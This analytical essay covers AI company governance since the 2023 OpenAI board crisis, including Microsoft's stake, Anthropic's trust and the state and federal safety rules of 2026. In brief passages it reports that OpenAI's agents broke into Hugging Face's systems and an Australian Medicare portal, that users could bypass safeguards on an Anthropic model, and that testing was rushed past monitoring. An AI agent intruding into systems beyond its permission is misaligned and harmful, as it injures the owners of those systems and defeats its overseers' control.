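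OpenAI had largely closed off that route, because its investors could not vote out the directors. But it had given staff and Microsoft claims on its future profits. The chapter calls these two groups "superstakeholders" because they want profits as much as ordinary shareholders do and can also cripple the company by withdrawing labour or computing power that it can't replace. The chapter goes further than Thornhill's column by explaining why keeping Microsoft off the board made so little difference. It argues that turning the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation would probably not have helped either, though it describes its own account of the crisis as speculative.

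The chapter emphasizes employees' shares, which give them a reason to want profits. But OpenAI's researchers had leverage because they were scarce, and researchers on plain salaries could also have threatened to leave. One of the chapter's proposed remedies is to give staff more shares if the company meets safety goals. This might make them less inclined to revolt, but it wouldn't reduce their power to do so. The chapter also expresses doubt that anyone can measure safety well enough, or that the dangers would show up before the shares pay out.

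### Microsoft's position since the restructuring

After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, worth roughly $135bn, according to *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025). The Foundation held slightly less, at 26%, but Microsoft did not have control because the Foundation appoints the directors. Microsoft also no longer had an observer at board meetings, having given up that role by July 2024, according to *It’s for the best that Microsoft and Apple won’t be observing OpenAI’s board meetings* (Meyer, 2024).

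OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. A Microsoft executive testified that the company's approval rights from 2019 covered the conversion. The new agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services. The caps on Microsoft's returns also ended. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

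The nonprofit's board also lost its power to cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The 2025 agreement required an independent panel to verify any such declaration and let Microsoft keep its rights to later models regardless. In April 2026 the two companies dropped the AGI clause, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported. The amended agreement also loosened Microsoft's hold on OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* that its licence was no longer exclusive, that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider, and that the share of revenue OpenAI pays it until 2030 would be capped.

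Microsoft alone could put less pressure on the board today than in 2023, because OpenAI buys computing from several suppliers, including Amazon, and Microsoft has come to depend on OpenAI as well. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10bn in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. But OpenAI's need for capital, where Thornhill's explanation begins, has grown. In spring 2026 it closed a $122bn funding round, nearly ten times Microsoft's entire commitment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) lists Amazon as the largest investor, with $50bn. Amazon will pay $35bn of that only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone.

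## Whether AI companies can govern themselves on safety

### How far Thornhill goes

Near the end of his November 2023 Financial Times column, Thornhill recalls an open letter from that March, in which hundreds of researchers warned of a "dangerous" arms race and asked for a pause in developing the most advanced models until stronger governance was in place. He then gives OpenAI's new board little time to show that it can align "innovation, profit and safety". But the letter was about the whole industry, and the board could only govern OpenAI. Thornhill doesn't call for regulation or say who should deal with the other companies in the race.

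In their joint Financial Times article, Thornhill and Waters leave open whether those companies have the same problem as OpenAI. They report that critics think self-regulation is bound to fail when the stakes are so high, but they don't endorse that view.

The paper's unsigned editorial, *OpenAI’s turbulent weekend*, was blunter. It said that if the developers of such powerful technology can't govern themselves, they "should expect to be governed". It expressed hope that the safety institutes promised by the UK and US governments would soon be running. It also said the debacle had strengthened the case for leaving AGI to an international, non-commercial institute modelled on Cern, the European physics laboratory.

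Thornhill's other columns show his own position more clearly. Seven months before the crisis, he wrote in *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age* (2023) that it was "madness to believe that profit-driven private companies alone will safeguard society's interests" in pursuing AGI. The word "alone" leaves room for a well-governed company to play a part, as long as it also has outside oversight.

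In March 2024, Thornhill wrote in the Financial Times' *Elon Musk may yet hold OpenAI to account* that OpenAI's board "cannot be counted on to provide robust oversight on its own", and that time was running out to create effective governance regimes for powerful AI companies. He complained that the US government's planned AI Safety Institute seemed to be making no progress. His view had moved from giving the new board a short trial to doubting that any OpenAI board would be enough, but he still didn't name a law or regulator that he wanted.

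Thornhill hoped Musk's lawsuit would provide some of the missing scrutiny, although he thought its legal arguments looked tenuous. Musk dropped that suit in June 2024 and filed another in federal court two months later. The second suit ended on procedural grounds, but it exposed an industry that Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) describes as consumed by power struggles and the profit motive. Thornhill was therefore right to expect more transparency, but accountability came mostly from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who made OpenAI keep its nonprofit in control.

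On 14 May 2026 the Financial Times published an opinion piece, *AI desperately needs more adult supervision*, that seems to extend the same argument. According to an AI Directory summary that appears to describe it, the piece took the Musk trial as a sign that the leading labs can't police themselves, and called for independent institutions that could step in against serious dangers without giving governments full control of advanced AI. But neither this summary nor the list of Financial Times articles on the aggregator QOSHE names the writer, and several of the paper's columnists cover the subject, so the piece can't be credited to Thornhill. The three columns that are certainly his do not discuss OpenAI's 2025 restructuring or the trust that Anthropic set up to choose its directors.

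### The step from one board to every company

In comments to Waters and Thornhill, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn takes a view close to Thornhill's later one. He likes the idea of AI companies designing "thoughtful governance structures", but says the crisis showed that such schemes are "less robust than one would hope", and that the world has to "step up its regulation game, both locally and internationally". His doubts are, if anything, more credible because he had invested in one such company, Anthropic, which named him as the lead investor in its first funding round in 2021.

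Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) made the full argument in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, published on the legal website Lawfare a week after Altman's return. Advanced AI costs so much that a research lab has to start selling products, and it must then keep choosing between caution and commercial success. Caution also makes hiring harder, because engineers can pick an employer whose board won't destroy the company. Investors may also prefer such companies. An AI company therefore cannot credibly commit to moving slowly.

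Lostri and her colleagues cite cybersecurity as a precedent. For decades the US government relied on voluntary frameworks while software makers shipped insecure products, until the Biden administration called for holding those companies more accountable. They argue that if society wants to slow AI down, it can't rely on AI companies to do it. They don't say what AI regulation should look like or whether it would be a good idea overall.

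Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion after serving on the board. In May 2024 they wrote in The Economist that they had joined OpenAI cautiously optimistic about its structure, but that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wanted governments to start making rules at once, and to stop the leading companies from shaping them to keep out competitors. Both had a reason to blame the structure, since WilmerHale had blamed their handling of the firing. But few other people have seen first-hand what happens when such a board uses its main power, which is to fire the chief executive.

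They also argued that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI. The general conclusion depends on this claim, because one company's failure proves little about the others unless it had a better chance of succeeding. OpenAI had unusually strong terms on paper, but it was a poor test in other ways. Its board included insiders, a share sale was pending, Microsoft held a licence, and the directors stayed silent about their reasons. Another company could avoid all these problems without government help.

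WilmerHale's findings also weaken the Lawfare argument. Lostri and colleagues assumed that the directors thought Altman was moving too fast, and they cited reports of a letter from OpenAI researchers about an algorithmic breakthrough called Q*. If safety wasn't the reason they fired him, the crisis shows that staff and investors defeated a decision nobody had explained to them, not that profit defeated a safety decision. Staff and investors might have reacted quite differently if the directors had shown them a dangerous model, or they might have revolted anyway because their shares were at risk, but no board is known to have tested this.

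A better argument for outside rules doesn't depend on the crisis. Even a board with complete control over its company can't control its competitors. If it holds back a dangerous model, a rival can release a similar one a few months later, and the board's investors will ask what the delay achieved. Better bylaws can't solve this problem, which the researchers raised in the March 2023 letter.

Good intentions don't solve the problem either, Robert Armstrong argued in *AI companies are just companies* (Financial Times, April 2026). He called comments by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about balancing safety and profit "just noise", because the incentives don't depend on what Amodei cares about. According to the financial news digest *Thursday* (2026), Armstrong would make companies liable for harm, so that investors lose money when safety fails.

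Some evidence from 2026 supports this view. The commentary *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned managers about inadequate monitoring of new models during testing. The managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is the employees' account, but it closely resembles the corner-cutting Thornhill feared, and the events took place after the restructuring had given OpenAI's safety committee the power to halt releases.

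### Anthropic's trust

The other possible reply to OpenAI's failure is that somebody could build a better governance structure. Anthropic is the main test of this idea. It is a public benefit corporation, with a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission. It became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, three years after the OpenAI crisis.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the governance arrangements in Anthropic's share prospectus. The trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026), the seven founders hold this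 majority through a single special share and lose it if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The article also reports that the trust's power has no end date, although the company can amend it with the agreement of several parties.

The trust adds a second check, because the trustees could replace four of Anthropic's directors if the board gave way in a dispute with the chief executive. It doesn't give the directors themselves more power over a chief executive than OpenAI's had, since OpenAI's directors could already dismiss theirs. But OpenAI had no such trustees in November 2023, and once its directors gave way, they had to negotiate over their successors with the man they had fired. Anthropic's trustees could also change the board gradually, well before a dispute became an emergency. Staff and investors would have less to offer the trustees or threaten them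 with, because the trustees own no shares and don't run the company.

The founders' votes prevent outside shareholders from gaining control by buying up shares, which is how listed companies usually lose their social commitments. But the same votes also protect the founders, whom the trust would most need to restrain. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

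The trust also has no hold over the engineers or the computing supply. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply its computing, so a serious dispute could put the company in much the same position as OpenAI in 2023. Any sign of a dispute would now also affect the share price within minutes.

The prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Frazier said he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board. Under OpenAI's rules, an internal group assesses the risks and makes recommendations, Altman or somebody he designates decides, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release. On this one point, OpenAI's overseers now have a more definite power than Anthropic's.

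There is no publicly known case of the trust's directors overruling Amodei, so nobody can say whether they have effective control. The closest test came in June 2026, when people raised concerns that users could bypass the safeguards on Fable, a public version of Anthropic's powerful hacking-capable model Mythos. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* reports that the White House put export controls on both models and that Amodei responded by suspending access altogether. Anthropic considered the problem narrow. Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had reportedly taken his concerns to government officials. The pressure that led to the models' withdrawal therefore came from an investor and the government.

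Amodei doesn't argue that Anthropic's structure is enough. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still recommended "limited rules" until there was evidence for stronger ones. By June he wanted the government to have the legal power to block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and he published his essay with a legislative proposal on testing advanced models. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance, the danger Toner and McCauley had warned about.

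### What outside rules can compel

Toby Ord had a reason to value OpenAI's structure despite its weakness. "I don't see any alternatives," he told Waters and Thornhill. "You could say government, but I don't see governments doing anything." That was a little harsh even then, since 28 countries had just met at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of AI. The meeting produced no binding rules, though some exist three years later.

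California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers (November 2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. It covers developers with more than $500m in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, and carries fines of up to $1m for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster (July 2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

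These laws can require a company to disclose information, and the Illinois law will also require it to let auditors in. None of the duties listed here lets a state official stop a release, and a $1m fine is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Still, Thornhill left open how overseers would find out what was going on, and disclosure gives them a way to do so. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little.

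Investors may also benefit. *It is time AI started to play by the rules*, published in the Financial Times while New York's bill awaited the governor's decision, cited the former shareholders of Lehman Brothers and AIG, who learned in the 2008 financial crisis how much investors can lose when their company causes a systemic disaster.

Reporting duties have limits too. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and then left the case off its published list of incidents. California's law requires companies to report to a state office, so it would not have ensured that Australia heard any sooner.

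The federal government has gone much further than the states, though less predictably. In spring 2026 it still relied mostly on requests. The White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. In May Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the Commerce Department early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The government imposed export controls in June and later eased those on Anthropic's Mythos 5, but only for American organisations on an approved list.

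These controls are the clearest American example of an outside authority forcing a company to withdraw a model, and they show that Ord was too pessimistic about whether governments would act. They are less reassuring about how governments act. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, says in The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* that federal policy went "from implausibly libertarian to increasingly draconian and opaque" within weeks. Export controls are also a national security tool, so they may do little about dangers that don't involve foreigners getting hold of a model. The Financial Times' *It’s clear we won’t regulate AI for safety’s sake* (2026) is close to Ord's original position and gives up on global regulation entirely.

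Company leaders and President Trump signed the White House commitment of 29 September 2026, but Görgen reports that it is only "morally binding". It encourages companies to put controls on their models during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which is each company's own board of directors, according to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. The commitment therefore relies on company boards to act on what the auditors find, even though the OpenAI board's most important decision, to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, was reversed within a week.

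The companies' leaders have not been consistent about who should write the rules. The Rundown AI (2026) quoted Altman in July as writing in the Financial Times that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". Görgen reports that Altman also told OpenAI's employees the labs would have to set up a standards body without the government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing one since July, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Among other things, it would define how companies report incidents. The three companies plan to launch it by early 2027, about when the New York and Illinois laws take effect.
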